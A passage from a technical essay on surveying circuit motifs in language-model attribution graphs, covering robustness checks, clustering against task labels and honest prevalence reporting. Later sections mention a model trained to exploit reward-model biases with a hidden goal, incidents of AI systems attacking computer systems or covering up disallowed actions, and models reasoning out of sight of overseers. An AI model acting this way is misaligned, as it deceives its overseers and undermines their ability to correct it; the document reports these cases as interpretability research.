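The first three comparisons should match results prompt by prompt. Suppose a survey of 300 prompts finds a motif in 60 graphs with the first dictionary and in 50 with the second, and 40 of these are the same prompts. Then 67% of the original instances also appear with the second dictionary. This would be strong agreement, because two unrelated sets would share only about 10 prompts (60 × 50 / 300). An overlap of 12 would be little better than chance, even though the motif's frequency would still be similar with both dictionaries.

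If a motif disappears at a second threshold, its edges may be real but weak. If it disappears with a second transcoder, either the first transcoder created it or the second missed a feature. An intervention that uses neither transcoder, such as replacing the model's whole internal state at one position with its state from another prompt, can help decide between these explanations. If the neuron graph has too many nodes to group reliably, it can't be interpreted, so it doesn't count against the motif.

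The second model needs separate treatment because two models may work differently. Claude 3.5 Haiku planned the rabbit couplet and Gemma-2-2B improvised it, so Gemma's lack of a plan isn't evidence that Claude's plan was an artefact. Researchers should report survival separately for each motif and each of the four changes, since a single overall pass rate wouldn't show whether a motif depends on the dictionary, the threshold, the type of node or the model.

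## Testing whether motifs cut across human task labels

Human task labels can fail to match a model's mechanisms in two ways. A model may use several mechanisms for one task (diversity within tasks) or one mechanism for several tasks (reuse across tasks). Either can happen without the other. Suppose a model adds small numbers from memory and large ones by a procedure, and uses neither method elsewhere. Splitting "addition" into two labels would fix the mismatch. If a model instead answers geography and literature questions with one lookup mechanism, merging those two labels would fix it. Motifs fully cut across task labels only if both mismatches occur, because then neither splitting nor merging is enough by itself.

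### Several circuits for one task

Variation within a task is easiest to see in indirect object identification, a task interpretability researchers have used for years. A typical prompt is "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", which the model should continue with "Justin". The usual method averages over many such prompts to find a single circuit, a set of components and connections that accounts for the behaviour. This hides any differences in how the model handles individual prompts.

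Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced each prompt separately. The traces explain attention and use no transcoder, so they aren't attribution graphs. For each important attention head, the researchers looked for a small set of signals from earlier components whose removal would stop the head attending to a particular word, then traced those signals back in the same way. They wrote 3,000 prompts, using 15 wordings and two orders for the names, and grouped the traces by Jaccard overlap.

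The traces fell into families, but the basis for the grouping differed between models. In GPT-2 Small, traces grouped by the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size and design, they grouped mostly by wording, such as "working at the" or "commuting to the". Gemma-2 2B's traces didn't split cleanly by either, and two with the same wording were hardly more alike than two chosen at random.

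The split in GPT-2 depends on whether the answer is the first or second name. The same head copies the name in both cases, but very different signals direct it. When the answer is the second name, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. Another head writes a matching signal at the end of the prompt, and the copying head attends to "Kelly" because the signals match. This can't work when the answer is the first name, so the model relies on more general information about position and parallel structure.

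Comparing components alone could miss this difference. Franco and colleagues found that the families were much less distinct when they compared only components or edges, without the signals. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, a later version of the study, similarly reports that for prompts in four languages, the components recur across languages but the signals are often specific to one.

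### Different circuits can do the same work

Separate families of traces don't prove separate mechanisms. Makou and colleagues found that circuits for copying differed with word frequency but worked almost interchangeably. They also compared circuits extracted from repeated samples of words of the same frequency. In their largest model, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three such circuits, yet each circuit was about as accurate on the other samples as on its own. Much of the variation in structure therefore came from the extraction method.

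A transfer test can separate the two possibilities by checking whether a circuit found on one kind of prompt still works on another, but Franco and colleagues did not run one. The GPT-2 families probably reflect different computations, because their signals differ in content. The evidence is weaker for Pythia, where many of the same heads carried closely matching signals in the two families they compared.

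In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) ran transfer tests on four tasks in three models. They wrote several variants of each task, changing the wording, complexity or subject. For each pair of variants, they checked whether either variant's circuit could replace the other's without losing more performance than sampling noise would explain.

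| Task | Works in both directions | Works in one direction | Works in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding means keeping track of which things go together. For example, given a prompt in which a key is in one box and a rose is in another, the model has to name what one of the boxes contains. Sequence completion means continuing a repeated sequence.

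The seven pairs that transfer in neither direction are the best evidence for diversity within tasks. Transfer in only one direction is hard to interpret, because one circuit may be larger and contain most of the other. Makou and colleagues found this asymmetry in copying. In their largest model, circuits for rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common words, while circuits for common words were 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. They attribute the difference to circuit size. So only about 5% of the 136 pairs give clear evidence of separate mechanisms, and that figure depends on which variants the researchers chose to write.

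Rai and colleagues also showed why a successful circuit doesn't establish that a task has only one mechanism. They mixed addition and entity binding in equal parts and extracted a single circuit from Llama-3.1-8B. On a scale where 1 means the circuit recovers the full model's performance, it scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. The circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the one for entity binding alone scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit had combined parts of both.

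### Shared parts and shared mechanisms

Early evidence for reuse across tasks came from comparing attention heads. In 2024 Merullo and colleagues found that GPT-2 Medium's circuits for indirect object identification and for naming the colour of a listed object shared 78% of their heads. They took this as a sign that the two tasks had an algorithm in common. But a component can appear in both circuits just because the model needs it for nearly every task.

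Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us*, tested this alternative with six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions, in five models. They extracted a circuit from each of 1,000 examples per task, then defined the task's circuit as the parts that appeared in at least half of them. They measured consistency as the share of an average example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. For specificity, they disabled whole circuits and calculated

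specificity gap = drop on task A without A's circuit − average drop on task A without another task's circuit

If the gap is near zero, disabling the circuit for Boolean logic harms addition about as much as disabling the circuit for addition does.

| Parts of the circuit | Median consistency | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP layers | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
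| Individual neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

Whether tasks appear to share motifs therefore depends largely on the size of the parts being compared. Every task seems to use the same mechanism when the parts are large, but even two examples of the same task seem to have little in common when the parts are small. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP layers and three were attention heads, one of which mainly attended to the start-of-text marker. These components look more like general infrastructure than a shared algorithm.

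Sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B, like neurons, were specific to tasks, and they were only slightly more consistent than neurons between examples. The nodes of attribution graphs are also learned features, so a survey that required identical features would probably get a similar result.

Li and Subramani treat sharing partly as a failure of the method, but they also suggest that training may favour reusable motifs, because a model that can apply the same operation in new contexts will generalise better. Testing that idea requires evidence of what the shared parts do, as well as that they are shared.

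### An addition feature in a list of references

The best evidence of this kind comes from the "6 + 9" feature that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for sums such as 36 + 59. Lindsey and colleagues noticed that it was also active in tables of astronomical measurements, tables of costs and academic citations. In one astronomical table, each measurement lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The feature was active where a measurement began at minute 6 and the model had to predict its end at minute 45.

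The citation is a more surprising case. After "Polymer, 36, 837," the model has to predict the publication year, 1995, which is the sum of the volume number, 36, and the year before the journal's first volume, 1959. The attribution graph contains five recognisable features from the arithmetic graphs, along with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in a year ending in 0.

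Lindsey and colleagues then replaced the "6 + 9" features with "9 + 9" features, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is strong evidence that the model reuses these features, because their role in plain sums predicted the specific new answer in a text that doesn't look like arithmetic. But the evidence comes from only one citation, and Lindsey and colleagues don't know how the model recognises that it should add in these contexts.

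The example also shows that the result depends on the choice of labels. It counts against treating "citations" and "arithmetic" as separate mechanisms, but it supports "addition", which is also a human category. Someone could reply that the model is doing the same task each time and only the subject differs. A survey should therefore fix its task labels in advance and specify whether they describe the subject of the text, its format or the operation the model has to perform. Otherwise, critics and enthusiasts can always redraw the labels to get the result they prefer.

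### Error signatures that mostly stay in one domain

Zhao and colleagues offer a larger-scale test of reuse. They trained a classifier to recognise mistakes in Llama 3.1 8B's written reasoning from its attribution graphs. The classifier received summary measures, such as the number of active features, the spread of their influence and the density of the graph, but no information about what the features represented.

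The table gives the classifier's AUROC, multiplied by 100. AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen wrong step as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen correct one, so random guessing would give 50 in the table.

| Training data | Boolean expressions | Arithmetic expressions | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 75.9 | 69.6 | 44.4 |
| Arithmetic expressions | 61.6 | 92.5 | 57.0 |
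| Word problems | 45.8 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| All three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |

The signatures carried over partly between Boolean and arithmetic expressions, but hardly at all between word problems and either of the other two. Simple measures of the model's confidence, which need no graph, did better than the transferred classifier in most cases. Training on all three domains worked well for arithmetic and word problems, but this doesn't show that the domains share a signature, because one classifier can learn three separate patterns.

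This is good evidence against a universal shape of error, but weaker evidence against shared motifs, because the classifier had no information about roles. The shape of the graph also contributed little to the classifier's score. Removing the topology measures lowered the score on arithmetic only from 92.5 to 90.9, while removing the measures of individual nodes lowered it to 88.3.

### Clustering graphs without seeing the labels

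A survey can test the match between motifs and tasks directly by grouping graphs without using their task labels, then checking whether the groups follow the labels anyway. The usual measure is mutual information, which is the amount that knowing a graph's cluster reduces uncertainty about its task:

I(C; T) = Σ p(c, t) × log₂( p(c, t) / (p(c) × p(t)) ), summed over all clusters c and tasks t

Here p(c, t) is the share of all graphs that are in cluster c and come from task t, while p(c) and p(t) are the overall shares of that cluster and task. The result is in bits. With two equally common tasks, it ranges from 0, if knowing a graph's cluster doesn't help predict its task, to 1, if the cluster fully determines the task.

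Suppose a survey has 100 graphs for factual recall and 100 for refusal, and sorts them into two clusters. In the first case, the table of counts is

| Task | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 90 | 10 |
| Refusal | 10 | 90 |

Each large cell contains 0.45 of the graphs and each small one contains 0.05. If clusters and tasks were unrelated, every cell would contain 0.25. The mutual information is therefore

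2 × 0.45 × log₂(0.45 / 0.25) + 2 × 0.05 × log₂(0.05 / 0.25) = 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53 bits

With a 70/30 split, the counts are

| Task | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 70 | 30 |
| Refusal | 30 | 70 |

The same calculation gives 0.12 bits. With a 50/50 split, they are

| Task | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 50 | 50 |
| Refusal | 50 | 50 |

Every cell then equals what chance would give, so the mutual information is 0.

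The measure falls quickly. In the 70/30 case, the cluster provides only 0.12 bits of information about the task, even though guessing the task from the cluster would still be right 70% of the time. Shuffling the labels in a table of this size would give about 0.004 bits on average, so 0.12 bits is still far above chance.

The chance level rises with the number of clusters and tasks. For N graphs, it is approximately (clusters − 1) × (tasks − 1) / (2N ln 2). With ten clusters, eight tasks and 200 graphs, random clusters would seem to carry about 0.23 bits, twice as much as the 70/30 table. A survey should therefore shuffle the task labels many times and compare the measured value with the values from shuffled labels. Dividing the result by the uncertainty about the task, 3 bits for eight equally common tasks, also helps make surveys with different numbers of tasks comparable.

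Rai and colleagues have come closest to running this test. They listed the connections that mattered most on each example and clustered the examples without using task labels. Across three mixtures of tasks, every cluster contained examples from only one task. In GPT-2, they found four clusters for indirect object identification and three for sequence completion. If the two tasks were equally common, the mutual information between cluster and task was 1 bit, the maximum. These results suggest diversity within tasks and show no sign of reuse across them.

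However, their choice of what to compare made this result more likely. They matched specific connections between components, but a role motif can recur without those connections. The tasks also had very different formats, and Franco and colleagues' results for Pythia show that differences in wording alone can lead to different circuits for the same task.

A fairer test for motifs would describe each graph by its roles and signed edges. The labels would come from someone who didn't know the task, and all references to the subject would be removed. Unsigned three-node wiring profiles would be a poor choice because they look nearly the same for every task. Each task should also appear in several formats, and the formats should overlap between tasks. "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and a refusal in a chat differ in so many ways that almost any method could tell them apart.

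### Why low information isn't enough

Clusters that carry no information about tasks might reveal mechanisms that serve many tasks, but they might also be noise. Assigning graphs to clusters at random would give mutual information near zero. So would grouping them by an irrelevant property, such as prompt length, if it is distributed the same way in every task. Bad labels and inconsistent pruning also lower the mutual information, so a careless survey could seem to show that motifs cut across tasks.

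A second test is therefore necessary: the motif has to predict the results of interventions on unseen prompts. A survey could do this in four steps:

1. Define the motifs using one set of prompts, and set aside new prompts, including some from tasks that did not appear in the first set.
2. Build graphs for the new prompts and record which motifs they contain.
3. Write down the result that each motif's causal profile predicts, leaving out results that the patching method nearly guarantees.
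4. Run the interventions, and run equally strong ones on equally influential features in graphs without the motif.

The fourth step is necessary because disrupting any influential feature might change the answer. For a default-and-inhibit circuit, for example, the prediction would be that the model declines to answer when researchers suppress the evidence. The invented figures below show how often that happens for two tasks:

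| Task | Motif present | Motif absent |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about people | 80% | 25% |
| Questions about medicines | 76% | 22% |

In this example, the motif changes the success rate by about 55 percentage points and the task changes it by only 3 or 4, so the motif is a much better predictor of what the model will do. If the rates had been 80% and 78% for people but 25% and 22% for medicines, the task would have been the better predictor, and the motif would have added almost nothing.

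The two tests together have four possible outcomes:

| Information about the task | The motif predicts interventions | The motif doesn't predict interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A mechanism that cuts across tasks | Possibly noise |
| High | A mechanism tied to a task | Possibly a grouping by subject or wording |

Rai and colleagues' clusters did reasonably well on a related test. They extracted a circuit from each cluster and measured how well it worked on unseen examples. In GPT-2, circuits from sequence completion clusters worked on sequence completion but almost never on indirect object identification, and vice versa for circuits from indirect object identification clusters. Circuits from random groups of the same examples showed no such division.

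Their results within tasks were less clear. Among the seven pairs of variants that transferred in neither direction, the clusters produced a clear division in four, and random groups did so in two. For the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. The researchers set the number of clusters to the number of variants, so these runs partly depended on the labels.

Most of the other evidence on prediction comes from single cases. The change from 1995 to 1998 is one. Zhao and colleagues describe another, in which Llama 3.1 8B multiplied 7 by 14 too early while working out 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). Their classifier flagged the step, and they traced the error to a multiplication feature in the last layer. When they set that feature to zero, the model added 7 to 14 and reached the correct answer, 147. Both interventions changed the model's behaviour as expected from the feature's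 role, but neither shows how often such predictions succeed.

### What a model-native category would require

A stable model-native category is a stronger claim than a recurring pattern. For a motif to qualify, a survey would need to show that:

- **It predicts.** The motif's causal profile holds on unseen prompts, including prompts from tasks that played no part in defining it, and it predicts better than the task label does.
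- **It is reproducible.** Other people applying the definition, or the same clustering method applied to a new sample of prompts, sort most graphs the same way.
- **It belongs to the model.** It survives a change of transcoder, pruning threshold and type of node.
- **It has a boundary.** Graphs with the motif differ from those without it by more than an arbitrary cutoff on a smooth scale.

A category can be the model's own and also match a human one, so the four requirements don't include low mutual information with tasks. If a model used one mechanism whenever it had to add, and only then, that mechanism would meet all four requirements and agree perfectly with the label "addition". Low mutual information matters for the separate claim that a category cuts across tasks. To support that claim, the motif should also appear in several tasks that people would not normally group together, and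 some of those tasks should contain graphs without it.

The requirements apply to one model at a time. Franco and colleagues found families that follow name order in GPT-2 and wording in Pythia, so a category can be stable in one model and absent from another. Finding the same category in several models would support a broader claim about language models.

### The case for a continuum

The requirement of a boundary may be the hardest to meet. Motifs may plausibly be convenient summaries of computations that vary smoothly, much as "hill" and "mountain" summarise a range of heights, in which case their names would reflect where people decided to draw lines. For example, two-hop lookups can rely on the intermediate step to any degree, and evidence can weaken a default by any amount.

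Some of the evidence fits this view well. Rai and colleagues compared entity-binding circuits in Qwen2.5-7B for different positions of the relevant item in a list. Edge overlap was 0.60 to 0.76 between circuits for neighbouring positions and fell steadily with distance, to 0.41 between the first and eighth. The circuit for the first position scored 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on those for the eighth. Someone who tested only these two positions would probably report two mechanisms, but the positions in between suggest a gradual change.

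Errors in reasoning also lack clear borders. When Zhao and colleagues plotted their graph measures in two dimensions, the incorrect steps lay within the larger spread of correct steps, although some correct steps occupied a region of their own. Li and Subramani likewise ask whether researchers should define a circuit as a "soft" or "fuzzy" subgraph that varies between inputs.

Clustering cannot settle the question alone, because most clustering methods will divide a continuum into groups if asked to. The number of groups is often a choice. Arora and colleagues set it to 64 when they grouped neurons in their graphs about state capitals. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, make the choice explicit. They sample 500 continuations of a prompt and cluster them by meaning and by the transcoder features that contributed to them, minimising

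H + β × (γ × D(meaning) + (1 − γ) × D(mechanism))

H is the entropy of the clusters, which is higher when there are more of them. Each D measures how far the continuations lie from the centre of their cluster, and γ sets the balance between meaning and mechanism. β controls the level of detail, from a single cluster when it is close to zero to one cluster per continuation when it is very large.

For the question "Who sang the song 'If god was one of us?'", Cho and colleagues raised β in three steps and found that the finer clusters inherited many of their most important features from the coarser ones. This nesting suggests that the divisions aren't arbitrary, but also that no single level of detail gives the true number of mechanisms. Cho and colleagues also steered the model with features taken from the clusters and report that the effects support a causal role for them. Clusters can therefore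 help predict the effects of interventions even if a researcher chose how fine to make them.

Their results also complicate the idea that a mechanism corresponds to the meaning of the model's output. Continuations grouped by meaning often depended on different features, and those grouped by the features they depended on often differed in meaning.

A survey could compare the two views by giving each graph a score as well as a category. For two-hop lookup, the score could be the mediated share, the part of the source's influence that passes through the intermediate step. Researchers would then swap the intermediate on new prompts and record how often the answer changes as predicted. These invented results show what each view would lead them to expect:

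| Mediated share | Success rate if the motif is a category | Success rate on a continuum |
|---|---|---|
| 0–25% | 10% | 15% |
| 25–50% | 15% | 38% |
| 50–75% | 85% | 62% |
| 75–100% | 90% | 85% |

A sudden rise would support a real boundary, especially if few graphs scored near it. Within each test, every swap would need to have the same strength. It would be worth repeating the test at several strengths, because the model's output can change abruptly once one answer overtakes another. If the threshold moved whenever the strength changed, it would reflect the intervention rather than a division between two kinds of computation.

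## Reporting how common a motif is

To measure how common a motif is, researchers need to count both the graphs that contain it and the graphs in which it could have appeared. A catalogue of examples gives only the first count. Suppose a catalogue lists ten two-hop lookups and two default-and-inhibit circuits. Lookups may be five times as common, but if the researchers traced fifty geography questions for every question about a stranger, default circuits appeared ten times as often per relevant prompt.

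### What "a quarter" means

Lindsey and colleagues say they get satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts, though they find this figure hard to pin down. The cases they highlight are successes, which show that a mechanism operates in a particular context. They suspect that similar mechanisms operate more widely but don't guarantee it, and they say that the limits of their tools biased the sample. They also say that even a successful graph captures only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

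The one-quarter figure is the share of attempted prompts whose graphs the researchers found satisfying. It doesn't measure how much of the model's computation the graphs explain. It also isn't a success rate for text in general, because the researchers chose the prompts and decided what counted as satisfying. Finally, it doesn't distinguish graphs that nobody could trace from graphs that were clear but taught the reader nothing, which a survey would have to count separately.

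Taken at face value, the 25% figure leaves very wide bounds on how common a motif is. A motif found in every satisfying graph might be present on only 25% of the prompts tried, while one found in none of them might be present on 75%. The finding of planned words in about half of the poems has the same problem.

### From prompt to published motif

Researchers can only report motifs from graphs they can read. This favours short, familiar prompts whose important steps happen in MLP layers. It hides choices the model makes through attention, defaults that stay suppressed, and unusual text. In the five-organisation review, Lindsey and colleagues report that in many cases error nodes were too common for them to trace the important circuits.

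Researchers also choose graphs that interest them, which favours surprising intermediate steps and hides what Lindsey and colleagues call "boring" circuits. These circuits account for a large fraction of the active features and edges on a typical prompt. Addition problems, for example, activate many features that make the model more likely to output some number but don't determine which one. A survey should count these circuits but list them separately, because they would otherwise dominate the results.

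The same filter applies to grammar. The five-organisation review describes work by Hanna and Mueller on how a small Llama model processes "Because the suspect changed the file". The text could continue with "he was arrested" or "was discarded", and features that mark the end of a clause or the subject of a sentence determine which reading the model follows. Ordinary prose must require this sort of computation constantly, but few published graphs cover it.

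A survey should record a motif's share of the influence on the output as well as whether the motif is present, because other paths sometimes contribute more. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One bias favours chocolate in recipes, and the model recommended chocolate as the best ingredient for a soup. Features for reward-model biases promoted this answer only weakly. Stronger paths led to it from features that are active in ordinary recipes, such as features for herbs. Even so, suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables". A survey that recorded only presence would count this graph the same as one in which the bias features had nearly all the influence.

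A pattern then needs a name. Patterns that resemble human reasoning, such as planning, are easier to name than the late-layer features that make the model's likely next token less likely. Lindsey and colleagues often see these features but don't know exactly what they do or why they are so common. One of them lowers the probability of "rabbit" and raises those of "ra" and "bit". A survey could still count such a pattern by giving it a number instead of a name.

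Interventions reveal motifs with a single strong bottleneck more readily than those with backups, because a model with two routes to an answer may not change its output when researchers block one. Lindsey and colleagues tried to limit this bias by choosing their case studies before running the experiments meant to validate them. Published work also favours tidy and novel cases, so repeat examples of a known motif, such as two-hop lookup, and graphs that researchers couldn't interpret are rarely reported.

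These filters multiply. The table follows two motifs through them, using invented numbers for a sample of 1,000 prompts:

| Stage | Two-hop lookup | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts on which the model uses the motif | 40 | 300 |
| Readable graph | 24 | 75 |
| Interesting to the researcher | 16 | 5 |
| Nameable pattern | 14 | 5 |
| Successful intervention | 10 | 4 |
| Published | 5 | 0 |

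Agreement is seven and a half times as common as lookup, but every published example is of lookup. Most of this reversal happens when the researcher decides what is interesting, and readers can see that only if the survey reports its counts at each stage. Even with those counts, nobody can observe the values in the first row directly.

### Bounds for the graphs nobody could read

Take a survey of 1,000 randomly drawn prompts that yields 250 readable graphs, of which 50 show the motif. That is 20% of the readable graphs. Unreadable graphs leave the same kind of gap as positions that a filter rejects, because the motif could be present on none of the other 750 prompts or on all of them. Its prevalence could therefore be anywhere from 50 / 1,000, or 5%, to 800 / 1,000, or 80%. For a readable share r and a motif present in a share p of the readable graphs,

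lowest possible prevalence = r × p

highest possible prevalence = r × p + (1 − r)

The gap between the two always equals the unreadable share, here 75 percentage points. Drawing 10,000 prompts instead of 1,000 would not narrow it.

A motif is also unlikely to be equally common in readable and unreadable graphs, because it affects whether a graph is readable. A two-hop lookup tends to produce a clear path, so the share of readable graphs that contain one probably overstates how common it is overall. Default-and-inhibit circuits are probably undercounted, because they can be missing from the graph when they work.

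A random audit can narrow the range. The researchers draw 75 of the 750 unreadable graphs and put much more effort into each, for example by tracing attention, rebuilding the graph from neurons or comparing contrasting prompts. Suppose they find the motif in 6, rule it out in 54 and still can't read 15. The motif's share among the audited graphs is then at least 6 / 75 = 8% and at most 21 / 75 = 28%. The bounds for all 1,000 prompts become

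0.05 + 0.75 × 0.08 = 0.11

0.05 + 0.75 × 0.28 = 0.26

The range has shrunk from 5–80% to 11–26%. Allowing for sampling error in the draw of 75 graphs widens it to roughly 7–34%, still less than half as wide as the original range. If the 15 unresolved graphs resemble the other 60, the best estimate is 12.5%, well below the 20% from the readable graphs alone.

The draw has to be random, since auditing the graphs that look easiest to rescue would bring the original bias back. Auditing is also slow. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained reader can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes when the method works, but it failed on these graphs. If each took a full day, one person would need 15 working weeks to audit 75 of them.

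### What a survey should report

A reader needs six things to judge a claimed frequency:

1. The sampling frame, including the rule for choosing target tokens.
2. The number of graphs before and after each filter, with bounds that cover the unreadable ones.
3. The definition of each motif, fixed before anyone saw the graphs.
4. Labels from two people who worked separately without knowing the hypothesis, and how far they agreed.
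5. The graphs in which the motif was absent, and all the interventions that failed.
6. The graphs themselves, before pruning, so that others can repeat the count.

Raw agreement between the two labellers can look better than it is. Suppose each of them finds the motif in 60 of the 250 readable graphs, and they agree on 50 of these. They also agree that 180 graphs lack it, so they agree on 230 of the 250, or 92%. Two people who each marked 60 graphs at random would agree on about 63.5%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

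kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.635) / (1 − 0.635) = 0.78

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The survey should also say that in 20 graphs only one labeller found the motif, because those are the cases where the definition is unclear.

Intervention results also need denominators. If researchers test a random 20 of the 50 agreed candidates and 16 behave as the causal profile predicts, they can estimate that about 40 of the 50 would pass, or 16% of the readable graphs. A single run may mislead because the model's wording varies between runs. Lindsey and colleagues handled this well in another test of the model with the hidden goal, which had advised the user to call 911 after listing law schools. They sampled 50 continuations, and 42% mentioned 911 while 56% urged the user to vote. Suppressing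 the bias features reduced these figures to 6% and 0%.

A survey should also state how often its procedure finds motifs that aren't there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict emotional situations, because it didn't correct for the number of comparisons. Interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders and causal analyses, can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat explanations as statistical estimates, test them against specific alternatives and state the uncertainty.

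Checking 20 motifs for differences between eight tasks and the overall average takes 160 comparisons, and about eight of them would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. A network with random weights is a reasonable control for wiring motifs but is less useful for role motifs, since it wouldn't answer "Austin". False graphs, which pair a prompt with features from another prompt, test the labelling more directly.

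Méloux and colleagues also cite a study in which different research groups analysed the same brain-imaging data to answer the same question and got different results. Releasing the graphs would let others check whether motif counts vary as much between groups.

### The standard applied to one study

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* is the source of most of the well-known examples, so it makes a useful test of the standard:

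| Item | Met? | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling frame | No | Chose the prompts themselves |
| Counts at each filter | Partly | Gave rough shares for satisfying graphs and for poems with planned words |
| Definitions fixed beforehand | No | Did not formally preregister hypotheses |
| Two blind labellers | No | Made no blinded comparison, but fixed labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions |
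| Absences and failures | Partly | Described when the method fails and reported some unexpected results, without a full list |
| Released graphs | Partly | Published interactive graphs for the case studies, after pruning |

Lindsey and colleagues put the published graphs through an extra pruning step to make them easier to explore, and tagged key nodes so that this step wouldn't remove them. This helps readers follow the argument, but motif counts from these graphs would depend partly on which nodes the researchers found interesting enough to protect.

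Lindsey and colleagues did not set out to measure frequencies, so none of this is a fault in their study. They wanted to study the model with as few assumptions as possible, and they found planning in poems where they had expected improvisation. A survey with a fixed list of motifs could have missed that planning. Exploration has to come first, and the motifs then have to be counted on new prompts. The 1,000 Wikipedia graphs from Patel and colleagues have a better sampling frame and better released data, but nobody has counted the motifs in them.

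### Who might run a survey

Anthropic now seems unlikely to do it. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes a substantial change in the team's work. The team used to aim mainly to understand a model's mechanisms fully, by breaking the model into interpretable components and describing how they interact. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studying models at other levels of abstraction.

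One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only a model's written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at such unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models. The team also has incidents to investigate, including some in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up disallowed actions.

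*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Smith wrote with seven colleagues in December 2025, describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team had earlier moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well. Both teams may keep using attribution graphs, but counting motifs over arbitrary prompts is the kind of research they have moved away from.

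That leaves universities, non-profit groups and independent researchers, who already have most of what they need. According to the review by Lindsey and colleagues, the circuit-tracer library works with small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, the research group EleutherAI has released a second library, and Neuronpedia lets people build graphs without their own computing infrastructure. At about five cents a graph, labelling 1,000 graphs automatically would cost around $50. Most of the expense would be human time for checking labels, running interventions and auditing unreadable graphs.

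The drawback is that outsiders would be surveying small models. Lindsey and colleagues say that the behaviours and mechanisms studied in these models are often less "exciting" than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku, itself a 2024 model. A motif's frequency in Gemma-2-2B may be a poor guide to its frequency in current frontier models, which only the companies that build them can trace.

The companies' new priorities still give them a reason to want to know how common a motif is. Suppose investigators find the same motif in 60% of transcripts from incidents. If it also appears in 50% of ordinary transcripts, it explains very little about the incidents, but if it appears in only 3%, it is twenty times as common in the incidents and well worth pursuing.

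Failures to find something need a denominator too. Lindsey and colleagues warned in 2025 that a search with their method that turned up no problem would be only modest evidence that a model was safe, because the method could easily have missed it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has some dangerous mechanism, and that the method would reveal it a quarter of the time. After a search that finds nothing, the chance is still

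0.10 × 0.75 / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) = 0.077

or 7.7%. A company that didn't want to run a survey could still help by releasing unpruned graphs, with descriptions of their features, for a few hundred randomly drawn prompts.
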